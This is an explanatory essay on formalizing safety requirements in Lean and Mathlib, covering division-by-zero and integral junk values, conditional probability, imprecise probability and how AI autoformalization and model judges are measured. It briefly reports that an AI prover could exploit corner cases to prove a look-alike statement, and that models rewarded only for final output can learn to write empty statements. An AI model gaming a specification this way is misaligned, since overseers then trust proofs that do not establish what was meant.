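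*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a problem with the Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis that Loeffler first announced. It amounted to saying that if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. This is correct on paper, where ζ(1) is undefined. In Lean, however, ζ is a total function, so ζ(1) is some complex number, and nobody had chosen which one. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that if ζ(1) happened to be 0, then s = 1 would be a counterexample, and the formal statement would be false for a trivial reason unrelated to the Riemann hypothesis.

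Finding the value took some work. Mathlib defines ζ in three steps, starting with a function Λ₀ that has a proper value everywhere. Next it defines

Λ(s) = Λ₀(s) − 1/s − 1/(1 − s)

and then it multiplies Λ(s) by a factor that equals 1 when s = 1. At s = 1 the last term is 1/0, which Mathlib evaluates as 0, so ζ(1) is Λ₀(1) − 1. After a long calculation, Loeffler and Stoll showed that this is

½(γ − log 4π) ≈ −0.98

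where γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577. The value is not zero, so the original statement was correct after all. Buzzard mentioned in the discussion with Boldt that Mathlib's version now excludes s = 1 explicitly, although it doesn't need to.

This near miss did no damage, but it limits how far a reader can rely on Paulson's rule that theorems without division are safe. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis has no division sign in it, and a reader has to unfold the definition of ζ to find the division. Loeffler and Stoll warn that automated provers could make such oversights more harmful. An AI system might exploit a corner case that no mathematician cares about, and so prove or disprove an easy statement that only resembles the intended conjecture.

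### When machines write the proofs

People defend junk values largely because they save labour, but some Lean users have long argued that better software would make them unnecessary. In the discussion with Voss, Reid Barton wrote that Mathlib's approach is "just wrong". He argued that people who write a/b always need to know why b is not zero, and that if division required a proof of this as an input, automated tools could reuse the proof later. Johan Commelin asked how anyone would combine that with readable notation. In a later discussion, *Lean does not panic when division by zero*, opened by Inoue (2025), Voss called 1/0 = 0 an acceptable trade-off while theorem provers lack a convenient way to handle partial functions.

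Another user in that discussion, Kenny Lau, sketched an alternative within Lean. His division and square root return a condition and a number that becomes available once someone proves the condition. With these operations he stated and proved that the square root of x/(x − 1) is defined exactly when x ≤ 0 or x > 1. Ordinary Mathlib functions cannot express that theorem directly because they give the expression a value for every x. The drawback is that every formula needs the new operations, and comparisons such as "less than" need new versions too. Yury Kudryashov thought a library like this on top of Mathlib would be a nice project but had no time to build it.

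Clason and colleagues have adopted a stricter policy now that AI agents write their proofs. They aim to define each new function only where it makes sense, and they add conditions to their theorems to exclude Mathlib's junk values. This makes the proofs longer, which the researchers consider unimportant because no human has to write or read them.

However, the stricter policy gives people longer statements to read, and it doesn't ensure that those statements cover every case that matters. A translator who followed it for the pump would add the condition that the weight is positive, which would make clear that the theorem doesn't cover a patient whose weight is missing. Somebody would still have to ask the clinicians whether the pump should refuse to run for that patient or assume the lowest plausible weight and start treatment.

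## Ways to encode probability and uncertainty

The last part of the pump's requirement, that expected harm is below a bound, needs a formal account of what could happen and how likely it is. Mathlib supplies the definitions, some of which have their own junk values. More basically, the experts may not have specified whether "we don't know how fast this patient clears the drug" means that the clearance rate has a probability distribution or only that it lies somewhere in a range.

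### Measures, expectation and conditional probability

A measure assigns a size, from 0 to infinity, to sets of possible outcomes. When sets don't overlap, the size of their union is the sum of their sizes, even for an infinite sequence of sets. A probability measure assigns size 1 to the set of all outcomes, and the size of each set is its probability.

A random variable is a quantity that depends on the outcome, such as the harm to the patient. Its expectation is its average weighted by probability. If the harm is 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, the expected harm is 1. For continuous quantities, the weighted sum becomes an integral. Mathlib uses integrals for both discrete and continuous quantities.

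The conditional probability of B given A is the share of A's probability that also belongs to B:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Mathlib also relies heavily on Markov kernels (Degenne, 2025, *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library*). A Markov kernel takes a starting point and returns a probability measure. For example, it could take the current drug level and return the distribution of the level an hour later.

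### Infinite expected harm

Suppose a nurse answers each of the pump's alarms with probability 1/2. Each time nobody answers, the pump sounds another alarm and the harm to the patient doubles. The harm is 2 if the nurse answers the first alarm, 4 if the second, and 2ⁿ if the nth, which happens with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Each of the infinitely many possibilities adds 2ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 1 to the expected harm, so the expected harm is infinite.

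In Mathlib, the expected harm from the unanswered alarms is 0. Mathlib's documentation page *Bochner integral* defines the library's general-purpose integral in the usual way for integrable functions and as 0 for all others. A real function is integrable if it is measurable (regular enough to have an integral at all) and the integral of its absolute value is finite. The harm is not integrable, so a translator who writes "expected harm" with this integral can prove that it is below any positive bound.

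If the harm is capped at 2ᴺ, the expected harm is N + 1, which is 11 for a cap of 1,024 and 21 for a cap of about a million. Raising the cap eventually pushes the expected harm past any bound the clinicians might set, but removing the cap makes it 0 in Mathlib. If the pump also causes a guaranteed harm of 3, the expected total without a cap is still 0, less than the guaranteed harm alone. This doesn't create a contradiction, because Mathlib's rule that the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations requires both parts to be integrable, and the uncapped harm isn't.

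Mathlib has a second integral, for functions with values from 0 to infinity, and it gives the correct answer of infinity. The requirement then fails, as it should. But the clinicians' bound is a real number, and a translator might convert the integral to a real number to compare the two. Mathlib converts infinity to 0, so this brings the error back. The safe way is to convert the bound to the number system that includes infinity and compare the two there.

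This danger mostly affects upper bounds. Mathlib includes a theorem that a function with a nonzero integral is integrable, so a proof that the expected benefit is at least 5 also establishes that the expectation exists, but a proof that the expected harm is at most 5 does not. A translator who keeps the real-valued integral should therefore require both that the harm is integrable and that its expectation is below the bound. Requiring the bound only if the harm is integrable would let any non-integrable harm pass, as with the pump's missing weight.

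A different library might exclude some of these cases in its definition. *FormalML*, which announces a probability library for Rocq, describes a general conditional expectation that covers only measurable random variables that are nonnegative or have a finite expectation.

Many requirements don't have this problem. If the clinicians score a death as 100 and nothing scores higher, the harm to one patient is bounded. A bounded measurable quantity is always integrable under a probability measure, so the expected harm has its ordinary meaning. Total harm has no such bound when there is no fixed limit on the length of a treatment or the number of pumps in a fleet.

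Probabilities of events avoid this problem for the same reason, since a probability is the expectation of a quantity that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. ARIA's example specification, in which the chance of harming someone must be below one in ten thousand, is of this kind, and Dalrymple writes it as the expectation of a yes-or-no quantity. The only remaining condition to prove is measurability, because Mathlib's integral is also 0 for functions that are not measurable. This is seldom a practical risk, since such functions rarely arise unless a mathematician deliberately constructs one.

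### An equation that was hard to read

Boldt illustrated his worry about integrals with the last example in his Lean textbook, the change-of-variables rule. For functions of one variable it reads:

∫ over f(s) of g(x) dx = ∫ over s of |f′(t)| × g(f(t)) dt

Here s is a set of numbers, f is a differentiable function that never takes the same value twice on s, and f(s) is the set of values f takes on s. Students use this rule when they substitute t² for x in an integral.

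The Lean version places no condition on g, so if either integral equals 0, that could be its actual value or the default Lean assigns when an integral does not exist. Boldt wrote that he "couldn't translate this statement into math". He feared that one integral might not exist while the other happened to be zero, which would make the equation true in Lean but meaningless in ordinary mathematics.

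Sébastien Gouëzel answered that Boldt was absolutely right, and that a sanely written library should have a second theorem close by. Mathlib has one directly before the first, stating that the function on the left is integrable exactly when the one on the right is. Together, the theorems show that the two integrals either exist and are equal or both fail to exist. For instance, if g(x) = 1/x, f(t) = t² and s is the interval from 0 to 1, the left side is the integral of 1/x and the right side is the integral of 2/t. Both are infinite, and the equation in Lean is 0 = 0.

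Almost three years earlier, in the discussion Voss had opened about junk values, Gouëzel had used the same rule as an example of their advantages. Both sides are 0 when g is not integrable, so a user can apply the rule without first checking integrability. A reader who wants to know what the rule means still needs the second theorem, which Mathlib's contributors have written. The pump's requirement has no such accompanying theorem unless the translator thinks to add one.

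### Conditioning on an exact starting state

Expected harm usually depends on how the treatment starts, and this brings in conditional probability. In version 1.1 of ARIA's thesis, Dalrymple gives the general form of the properties that the programme wants to prove. With simplified notation:

for every θ, l(θ) ≤ P( B holds at time t₁ | A holds at time t₀ ) ≤ u(θ)

A is a precondition on the state of the system, and B is a later outcome. The two times and the limits l and u can all depend on the parameter θ.

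Suppose A is "the patient starts with exactly 5 mg of the drug" and B is "the level passes 10 mg within the hour". If the starting level has a continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 10 mg, then every exact value has probability zero, so the formula P(B | A) = P(A and B)/P(A) gives 0/0.

Mathlib's basic form of conditioning on an event A restricts the measure to A and divides it by the probability of A. If A has probability 0, this requires a value for 1/0, which Mathlib sets to 0 for real numbers but to infinity for the numbers from 0 to infinity that measures take as values. The restricted measure is 0 everywhere, and infinity times 0 is 0, so the result is the zero measure, which gives every set the size 0. Mathlib's *Classes for probability measures* includes a class for measures whose total is either 0 or 1, with the explanation that they appear naturally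 when conditioning on events.

Given a start at exactly 5 mg, the probability that the level passes 10 mg is then 0, and so is the probability that it doesn't. Every controller therefore meets the requirement "the level passes 10 mg with probability at most 0.0001", and no controller meets "the level stays at or below 10 mg with probability at least 0.9999", although clinicians would regard these as the same requirement.

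A translator can use a more advanced definition based on the disintegration theorem, whose formalization Degenne describes. The theorem splits the joint distribution of the starting level and the outcome into the distribution of the starting level and a Markov kernel from starting levels to outcomes. The kernel returns a probability measure for every starting level, even exactly 5 mg. However, according to Mathlib's *Regular conditional probability distribution*, it matches conditional expectation only for almost all starting levels, meaning all except a set with probability zero. The simple ratio formula is available only where a single value has positive probability, according to *Disintegration of kernels and measures*, another page of Mathlib's documentation.

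So the joint distribution doesn't determine what the kernel returns at exactly 5 mg. Replacing that one measure with any other would give a kernel that still satisfies the theorem. A claim about almost every starting level has a definite meaning under this encoding, but a claim about 5 mg depends on details of Mathlib's construction.

Conditioning on an event of probability zero is a mathematical problem as much as a problem with the library. Suppose two patients' drug levels are independent, each uniform between 0 and 1 mg, and someone reports that the levels are equal. How likely is it that the first patient's level is above 0.5 mg? Equality has probability zero, so one natural approach is to condition on the levels being nearly equal and shrink the tolerance toward zero. If "nearly equal" means that the difference is close to 0, the answer approaches 50 per cent. If it means that the ratio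 is close to 1, the answer approaches 75 per cent, because a given tolerance in the ratio allows a wider gap between high levels than between low ones. "The levels are equal" is compatible with both definitions, so whoever formalizes it has to choose one.

Two other encodings avoid the difficulty. The experts can replace the exact level with a range that has positive probability, such as 4.9 to 5.1 mg. Alternatively, the translator can treat the starting level as an input to the model instead of an event to condition on. A model of how the body clears the drug already gives a distribution of later levels for each starting level, including exactly 5 mg. These distributions form a Markov kernel that comes from the pharmacology and doesn't have to be recovered from a joint distribution. The parameter θ in Dalrymple's formula could serve as the input if it stood for the starting state.

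A stricter library would have exposed the problem immediately. In Prosa's *Library probsa.probability.conditional*, written for Rocq, the conditional probability function takes as an input a proof that the condition has positive probability. Nobody could supply that proof for a start at exactly 5 mg, so the requirement would not be a well-formed statement.

ARIA later gave conditional probabilities a larger role in its plans, when a revised text of the thesis added a technical objective of developing AI systems that estimate them with respect to a world model. Dalrymple explained there that the aim was to include methods whose estimates become correct only in the limit, alongside methods that give strict bounds. ARIA has since cancelled the technical area that contained this objective, but the formula with preconditions would raise the same question whoever computed it.

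### Probabilities that do not add up to 1

In Mathlib, a measure need not have a total of 1. A translator who wants a probability measure must either add an assumption about the measure or use a type that contains only probability measures. The Lean community's *Basic probability in Mathlib* treats this choice as one of a newcomer's first questions. A translator who writes only "let μ be a measure" allows the zero measure, which assigns 0 to every event and so makes every upper bound on harm true.

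Leaving out the assumption that a measure has total 1 may or may not matter, depending on who supplies the measure. Suppose the theorem is that harm has size below 10⁻⁴ under every measure that meets certain conditions. If the theorem is still true without the assumption, it covers all probability measures and more, so anyone who relies on it is safe. More often it becomes false, which alerts the translator. For example, if the harm never exceeds 1, its expectation is at most 1 under a probability measure but can be 5 under a measure with total 5.

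Omitting the requirement that the total measure be 1 is dangerous if somebody has to construct the model. Suppose an AI system must produce a world model, consisting of a set of outcomes and a measure on it, and prove that harm has measure below 10⁻⁴. If the formal definition of a world model requires only a measure, the zero measure qualifies, and the proof takes one line because every event has measure 0. Human auditors would have to notice a missing condition, which is harder than noticing an incorrect one.

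Rewording the requirement would reveal the fault here too. Under a probability measure, "the probability of harm is below 0.0001" and "the probability of no harm is above 0.9999" are equivalent, but the zero measure satisfies only the first.

A total below 1 can also be legitimate, because a simulation may not finish on some inputs and the translator may record probabilities only for the runs that finish. Suppose 40 per cent of the runs never finish, and the finished runs that show harm have a total probability of 0.00005. The recorded probability of harm is within the upper bound of 0.0001, but if the unfinished runs all represent harmful treatments, the true probability is just over 40 per cent. In the appendix to his thesis, Dalrymple treats nontermination as a separate kind of uncertainty that probability cannot represent. The mathematical structures he cites as candidates allow for it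 by using distributions whose total may be less than 1.

### A probability distribution or a set

So far, the probabilities have been known. Now suppose the experts know only that a patient's clearance rate k lies between 0.1 and 1 per hour. The pump infuses the drug at 1 mg per hour, so the amount in the body eventually settles at 1/k, between 1 and 10 mg. The clinicians consider more than 5 mg harmful, and we want to know how likely harm is.

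The level passes 5 mg if k is below 0.2. A translator who needs a probability might use the uniform distribution, which treats all values alike. If k is uniform between 0.1 and 1, the chance of harm is 0.1/0.9, or 11 per cent. But the experts could have described the same patient by the final amount, 1/k, or by the drug's half-life, which is proportional to 1/k. If 1/k is uniform between 1 and 10, the chance of harm is 5/9, or 56 per cent. By the change-of-variables rule, a uniform distribution on 1/k makes values of k near 0.1 a hundred times as dense as values near 1. Treating all values alike therefore requires first choosing which quantity's values to treat that way.

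The translator can also use a Knightian set, which here contains every value of k from 0.1 to 1 without assigning them probabilities. Harm is certain at k = 0.1, so the worst-case probability of harm is 1.

| What the translator writes | Probability that k is below 0.2 |
|---|---|
| k is uniform | 11% |
| The logarithm of k is uniform | 30% |
| 1/k is uniform | 56% |
| k has some distribution with an average of at least 0.4 | Up to 75% |
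| k is any value from 0.1 to 1 | Up to 100% |

Every row except the fourth fits what the experts said. The fourth uses the extra fact that the average rate among patients is at least 0.4, and covers every distribution consistent with that fact. The worst such distribution puts about three quarters of patients just below 0.2 and the rest at 1. Imprecise probability uses sets of distributions like the one in the fourth row, which let experts state what they know without specifying the rest.

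Dalrymple warns about this choice in a footnote to the thesis. To illustrate the strategic case for the programme, he gave mainstream AI development a 50 per cent probability of ending in an accident, as the least confident value. He calls it a common mistake to assume that a set of outcomes such as "accident" and "aligned" comes with a natural measure that makes the two equally likely. Statisticians who recommend the maximum-entropy distribution, the one that adds the least information, need such a measure to start from. Dalrymple's argument for 50 per cent instead uses a distance between outcomes, and picks the distribution whose greatest distance from any other distribution is smallest.

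With two outcomes, that method gives equal weights. For the clearance rate k, it doesn't select a single distribution. If distance means the difference between two values of k, every distribution with an average of 0.55 does equally well, even though these distributions give different probabilities that k is below 0.2. If distance means the difference in 1/k, the method selects a different family of distributions, with an average final amount of 5.5 mg. The translator therefore has to choose a distance instead of a measure.

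The argument for using a distribution anyway is that a worst-case bound of 100 per cent gives clinicians little information and no way to rank two pumps that both have it. Enough readings of a patient's drug level would also correct a poor starting distribution, because they narrow down k whichever quantity was uniform at the outset. But a safety requirement also covers the first hours of treatment, before those readings exist, when the difference between 11 and 56 per cent comes entirely from the translator's choice of which quantity to make uniform.

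The choice makes no difference if the controller is safe for every value in the range. At 0.5 mg per hour, the final amount is at most 5 mg even when k is 0.1, so the probability would be zero in all five rows. But a rate that low may not work for every patient. Suppose the drug must also reach 1 mg to be effective. A patient with a k of 1 would then need at least 1 mg per hour, which would harm a patient with a k of 0.1. No fixed rate suits everyone, so only a controller that measures the drug level and adjusts the rate can meet the set-based requirement.

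### Why ARIA wants both kinds of uncertainty

A model of the pump contains different kinds of unknowns. The manufacturer has tested thousands of sensors and knows how often they give a bad reading, but nobody has comparable figures for k. A sensible requirement therefore uses probabilities for sensor errors and a range for k: for every k between 0.1 and 1, the probability of harm from sensor errors must be below 10⁻⁴. The translator would have to invent a distribution to give k a probability as well. If sensor errors had no probabilities, the worst case would include a sensor that gives a bad reading every time, and no controller could meet the bound.

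Dalrymple makes a more general version of this argument. He writes that a probabilistic model is more cautious than a deterministic one but can't replace a set of possibilities, because not every space of possibilities has a probability measure, or even a standard measure from which to build a uniform one. He therefore wanted the programme's modelling language to handle Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty "within one monad". A monad is a mathematical structure that defines what counts as an uncertain result and how to use it in the next step of a calculation. With a single monad, a model of an epidemic with unknown parameters and a model of a power grid with random faults could be combined into one larger model, and a proof could cover all of it.

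Ammann keeps the aim in version 2.0 and lists the move from deterministic to probabilistic to imprecise probabilistic models as one planned way to widen the programme's scope. She expects that richer representations of uncertainty may be necessary for sciences such as ecology and macroeconomics, where causes themselves are uncertain.

### Choosing before or after the coin toss

Once a model contains both kinds of uncertainty, their order matters. An adversary calls heads or tails, and somebody tosses a fair coin. If the adversary has to call before the toss, the call is right with probability ½. An adversary who calls after seeing the coin is right with probability 1. In formal terms, the difference is where "for every" or "for some" stands in relation to P:

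for every call c, P(the coin shows c) = ½

P(for some call c, the coin shows c) = 1

English often leaves open whether a choice comes before or after a chance event. "Whatever the patient's condition, the pump is safe with probability 0.9999" could mean that the condition is fixed before treatment and the random sensor errors come afterwards, or that the condition can change in response to those errors, at the worst possible moment. The second reading is never more optimistic than the first, because any condition that was possible before the errors is still possible after them. A translator who wrongly puts choice after chance gets too high a bound on the probability of failure and may reject a safe pump, while the opposite mistake may lead to accepting an unsafe one.

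Choosing the clearance rate before the sensor's errors occur is reasonable because a patient's metabolism does not react to those errors, but the same order is wrong for a hacker who can read the sensor and react. The thesis states the programme's overall goal in the order that suits the patient: for every initial condition C in a family of plausible ones, the probability of an unsafe outcome must be at most p per cent. This formula would cover the hacker only if C described a complete strategy for responding to events, not just a starting state.

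The same question arises in ARIA's harm specification, where "some person is harmed" is inside the probability. Suppose an AI controller runs a system that serves 100,000 people, each with an independent 1 in 100,000 risk of harm. Each person's risk is well below the limit of 10⁻⁴, but the probability that at least one of them is harmed is about 63 per cent, so the system fails the specification as Dalrymple wrote it. If a translator moved "person" outside the probability, so that the limit applied to each person separately, the system would pass. The sentence "The chance of harming someone is below one in ten thousand" could summarize either formula.

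Combining the two kinds of uncertainty in software is difficult for a related reason. Programmers expect to be able to swap two consecutive steps if neither uses the other's result. Mathematicians call a monad commutative when this is always allowed. The monad usually used to combine sets and probabilities is not commutative. It uses convex sets of distributions, which are sets that contain every mixture of their members. Consider a program that calls heads or tails by an unspecified choice, independently tosses a fair coin, and reports whether they match. If the call comes first, the probability of a match is exactly ½. If the toss comes first, the mathematics allows a different call for each result, so the probability can be anything from 0 to 1, even though nothing in the program makes the call depend on the toss.

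Dalrymple calls this "very inconvenient for probabilistic programming", and participants at the programme's first workshop asked whether variable names could provide a commutative alternative. In *Compositional imprecise probability*, Liell-Cock and Staton (2024) give each unspecified choice a name. In the coin example, the call becomes a named unknown with a single value, whichever line comes first. The probability of a match is then ½ in either order. Modelling an adversary who sees the coin requires two named choices, one for heads and one for tails. Liell-Cock and Staton prove that their model gives tighter bounds on the uncertainty than the convex-set approach. It also makes a hidden encoding choice visible, because the names show which unknowns can depend on which events.

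### Leaving randomness out

A translator can also remove chance from a model by replacing each random quantity with its average. Suppose nurses respond to the pump's alarm after 5 minutes on average, and a delay of more than 10 minutes causes harm. If the translator sets the delay to 5 minutes, it is trivial to prove that nobody comes to harm. If the delay instead follows an exponential distribution with the same average, the simplest model of random waiting, it exceeds 10 minutes in 13.5 per cent of cases.

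Epidemic models show the effect on a process in which each case can cause more cases. Both versions of ARIA's thesis list epidemiology as a possible application. The reproduction number is the average number of people whom one infected person infects while nearly everyone is still susceptible. With a reproduction number of 2 and a single first case, the number of new cases in a deterministic model doubles with each generation: 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so a translator can prove that the outbreak always grows in this model.

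In the simplest random model, infections and recoveries happen at random moments, and infections are twice as frequent. The first event after the first case is a recovery with probability ⅓, which ends the outbreak, or a new infection with probability ⅔. After a new infection there are two cases, and the outbreak ends only if the chains of infection from both die out. If q is the probability that the chain from one case dies out, then

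q = ⅓ + ⅔ × q²

This equation has the solutions ½ and 1. When the reproduction number is above 1, the smaller solution is correct, so the outbreak dies out half the time and the theorem that it always grows is false.

The deterministic model gives the correct average, since the expected number of new cases also doubles with each generation in the random model. But a typical outbreak doesn't look like that average, because half of the outbreaks die out and the rest eventually grow to about twice the size the deterministic model predicts.

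Adding randomness to an epidemic model also requires deciding how the number of infections varies from person to person. The simplest model lets some people recover almost at once while others remain infectious for a long time. If everyone is instead infectious for the same length of time, an outbreak that starts with one case has a 20 per cent chance of dying out, and if everyone infects exactly two others, it never dies out. All three models have a reproduction number of 2, so a report that gives only that number doesn't show which model was used.

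The choice between a deterministic and a random model matters much less when an outbreak starts with many cases. Even in the simplest random model, the chains of infection from ten independent cases all die out with probability (½)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The deterministic model is then a good guide to whether the outbreak will grow, but not near the beginning or end of an epidemic, when there are few cases.

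In these examples the deterministic model is too pessimistic, but the direction of the error depends on the reproduction number. Suppose a hospital's infection controls have reduced that number to 0.8. In the deterministic model, an outbreak that starts from one case shrinks immediately, so a translator can prove that the hospital never has more than one infected patient at a time. In the simplest random model, about 3 per cent of such outbreaks reach ten infected patients at once.

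## How AI systems make these choices when they translate

A language model that translates an outbreak report into Lean has to write down one model of the outbreak, and the usual process doesn't require it to mention others that fit the report. Automatic translation of informal text into a formal language is called autoformalization. Older systems relied on hand-written grammar rules and required users to write in a restricted form of English, according to the survey by Weng, Du and colleagues (2025), *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models*. Language models, which now do most of this work, accept ordinary prose.

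### From a sentence to compiled Lean

A language model writes from left to right, and in Lean the types come near the beginning. For the requirement that the pump's dose per kilogram never exceeds the limit, a model might write:

def DoseOK (D w L : ℝ) : Prop := D / w ≤ L

The word "def" introduces a definition, and Prop is Lean's type of statements. Getting this line takes four steps:

1. The model picks a type for each quantity, here ℝ.
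2. It picks library definitions, here Mathlib's division, which comes with a junk value.
3. It decides which conditions to add. Here it adds none, so the definition also covers a weight of zero.
4. Lean compiles the line, checking that every name exists and that the types fit together. If they don't, the model reads the error message, revises the line and tries again.

Compiling catches an invented library name or a number where Lean requires a function, but not a change from ℝ to ℕ in this line. Lean drops the remainder when it divides natural numbers. Suppose the hospital measures doses in whole micrograms and the limit is 100 micrograms per kilogram. A dose of 7,050 micrograms for a 70 kg patient is about 100.7 micrograms per kilogram, but Lean rounds this down to 100, so a slight overdose passes.

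An AI model can also make an encoding choice while repairing a compile error. Suppose A is a function that gives the drug level at every real-numbered time, and the model writes "A ≤ L". Lean rejects this because A is a function and L is a number. The model can fix the error by claiming A t ≤ L for every real-numbered time t, or A n ≤ L for every whole number n, which Lean converts to a real number automatically. The second version leaves out the times between whole numbers. The error message does not specify either fix, and anyone who reads only the final file will not know that the model made a choice.

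When a system also translates proofs, repeated compiling and revising makes the result more likely to differ from its source. In the loop Bastounis and colleagues describe, the system revises its Lean proof, using the informal proof as a guide, until Lean accepts it. The loop stops at that point whether or not the two arguments match, and if the informal proof is wrong, it can stop only when the system finds a different proof. Correct proofs can change too. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a proof that the trace of A² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is never negative when A is a real symmetric matrix. The informal proof first changes the coordinates so that A becomes diagonal. The Lean proof skips that step and uses the symmetry of A directly.

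Models may also learn from training to fill gaps with a library's conventions. Matched pairs of informal and formal text are scarce, and translating Lean into English is easier than the reverse, so researchers create pairs by having a language model describe existing formal text. Weng and colleagues report that one project used GPT-4 to do this for Mathlib and for Isabelle's largest collection of proofs. The formal half of each pair contains the library's conventions, but the English half may leave them out. A model trained on such pairs would plausibly learn to add those conventions without being asked, though this effect is hard to measure.

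Some systems add a review step. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ReForm*, trained a model to write a draft, check it against the original problem, and revise it until the check finds no fault. They rewarded final statements that compiled and that a second model judged faithful. They also rewarded accurate checks, because a model rewarded only for its final statement can learn to write empty ones. On 644 problems from the Putnam, a college mathematics competition, the smaller of their two models produced faithful statements for 57.3 per cent, compared with 40.8 per cent for the same model trained on the same data without the review step.

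Their results also show that a successful compile is weak evidence that a statement preserves the original meaning. The figures are percentages of the Putnam problems, and a language model judged which statements were faithful. All the systems date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not describe current ones.

| System | Compiled | Compiled and faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel V1 (Workbook version) | 62.1 | 9.3 |
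| Kimina Autoformalizer | 69.7 | 25.1 |
| Goedel Formalizer V2, larger model | 74.2 | 41.4 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 45.8 |
| ReForm, larger model | 83.1 | 62.3 |

Statements from Goedel V1 and GPT-5 compiled about equally often, but GPT-5's were faithful five times as often. A review step can close part of this gap by comparing the formal text with the source. It is less likely to help with the pump, since "D / w ≤ L" matches "the dose per kilogram never exceeds the limit" almost word for word.

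### How researchers measure faithfulness

In *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2025) distinguish two criteria that the word "faithful" tends to blur. An equivalence criterion defines when an informal text and a formal one have the same meaning, and a validation criterion is a test that a computer can run as a substitute for the equivalence criterion. Formal languages usually can't capture everything in the informal text, so the equivalence criterion covers only the aspects of meaning that matter for the task. Under their definition, one text can have several formal versions that are not equivalent to each other, provided each meets the equivalence criterion.

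That last allowance covers encoding choices. If nobody has decided whether the type of number matters for the pump, the real-number and double-precision versions of "ten doses" are both faithful. Both would pass a perfect measure of faithfulness, although the theorem is true in one and false in the other.

The oldest test is to have someone who knows Lean read both texts. This is slow, and the reader has to know the junk values of the functions involved. Most studies therefore use a language model as the judge. Often, one model translates the Lean statement back into English and another compares the result with the original. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared such a judge with Lean experts on the 244 test problems of miniF2F, a set of competition and school problems. They tested two translation systems, Herald and Kimina, with either one or 128 attempts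 per problem. The figures are the percentages of problems with a correct translation.

| Translator | Attempts per problem | Model judge | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 1 | 49.6 | 55.3 |
| Herald | 128 | 97.5 | 62.7 |
| Kimina | 1 | 58.6 | 88.1 |
| Kimina | 128 | 98.4 | 90.6 |

The judge's score was too low with one attempt and too high with 128. Part of the gap at 128 may arise because the experts read only the first translation that compiled, and a later one could have been correct. But repeated attempts would inflate the score even without this effect. *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) reports a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro made small changes to correct statements, leaving more than 95 per cent of the text the same. Two widely used open models, acting as judges, passed about 9 per cent of the altered statements. At that rate, if a judge's mistakes are independent, the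 chance that at least one of eight wrong drafts passes is 1 − 0.91⁸, or about 53 per cent.

*FormaRL* (2025) measured a similar effect directly. Its judge rejected as few as 52 per cent of deliberately wrong translations of miniF2F problems when the translator had eight attempts. On ProofNet, a set of problems from undergraduate textbooks, the figure fell as low as 16 per cent. Retrying until a judge accepts a translation therefore partly selects for errors the judge misses.

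Stronger judges still make many mistakes. Chen and colleagues tested seven models on 859 human-written statements that experts had labelled faithful or unfaithful. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the experts 85.8 per cent of the time. Based on the experts' error rates, a judge that approved every statement would have agreed with them about 74 per cent of the time. Of the statements Gemini approved, 15.6 per cent were unfaithful.

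Back-translation is especially poor at revealing encoding choices. "D / w ≤ L" comes back as "the dose divided by the weight is at most the limit", which matches the source exactly but doesn't mention what happens when the weight is zero. Bastounis and colleagues object more generally that someone must also show that the back-translation is faithful. They argue that resolving ambiguity in mathematical text is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. But this is a worst-case result, so we can't infer from it how often a translator will fail on ordinary text.

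In a stricter test, a prover must show in Lean that the new statement and a trusted reference imply each other. If the reference is "D ≤ L·w", the test correctly rejects "D / w ≤ L", because the two disagree when the weight is zero and the dose is positive. But any two theorems that Lean can prove imply each other, so unless the test limits what the prover may do, "2 + 2 = 4" would pass as a translation of Fermat's Last Theorem. And if the prover fails to find a proof, the two statements may still be equivalent.

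The reference also contains only one answer to each question that the source left open, so a translator passes only by making the same hidden choices, even when others are equally defensible. A new scientific model usually has no reference, because producing one is the task.

### How often human experts get it wrong

Human translators also make mistakes, so a fair assessment of an AI system compares its error rate with theirs. Chen and colleagues tested judges on 859 human-written formal statements from miniF2F and ProofNet. Experts found errors of meaning in 16.4 per cent of the miniF2F statements and 38.5 per cent of the ProofNet ones.

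Chen and colleagues also had people check the output of their smaller model. Reviewers accepted 86.1 per cent of its statements for the miniF2F test problems and 69.4 per cent for ProofNet. The human-written statements were right 83.6 and 61.5 per cent of the time, so the model did slightly better than the people who built the benchmarks. The comparison is rough because the model's figures cover only the test problems, while the human figures cover both collections in full, and because the researchers were grading their own system. Still, it gives reason to doubt that handing the translation to a human would, by itself, be safer.

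Ospanov and colleagues also audited miniF2F and found errors in about 40 per cent of its formal statements, more than twice the rate that Chen and colleagues reported. The rate was higher largely because they wanted each formal statement to be as hard as the original competition problem, and so counted simplifications as errors. They marked 88 statements as simplified and another 81 as excessively simplified. A further 16 were impossible to prove, one because of a missing pair of brackets. If these groups don't overlap, they make up 185 of the 488 problems, or 38 per cent.

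Simplified statements can inflate an AI system's score. Ospanov and colleagues used the Kimina translator with a prover called Goedel-V2 and obtained proofs for 77.5 per cent of the original test problems. The score dropped to 49.2 per cent when they gave no credit for proofs of excessively simplified versions.

One problem they marked as simplified turns on division by zero. A 1990 competition asked for the positive solution of

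1/(x² − 10x − 29) + 1/(x² − 10x − 45) − 2/(x² − 10x − 69) = 0

which is 13. Whoever formalized it added three conditions, that none of the denominators is zero. The competition problem doesn't state them, and Ospanov and colleagues removed them as unnecessary help for the prover.

A mathematician would regard the conditions as implied, because the equation makes no sense without them. In Lean, removing them adds three cases, one for each denominator that can be zero, because Mathlib treats a fraction with a zero denominator as 0. The theorem is still true because in all three cases the remaining fractions don't add up to 0. When the first denominator is zero, for example, the other two denominators are −16 and −40, and −1/16 + 2/40 is −0.0125.

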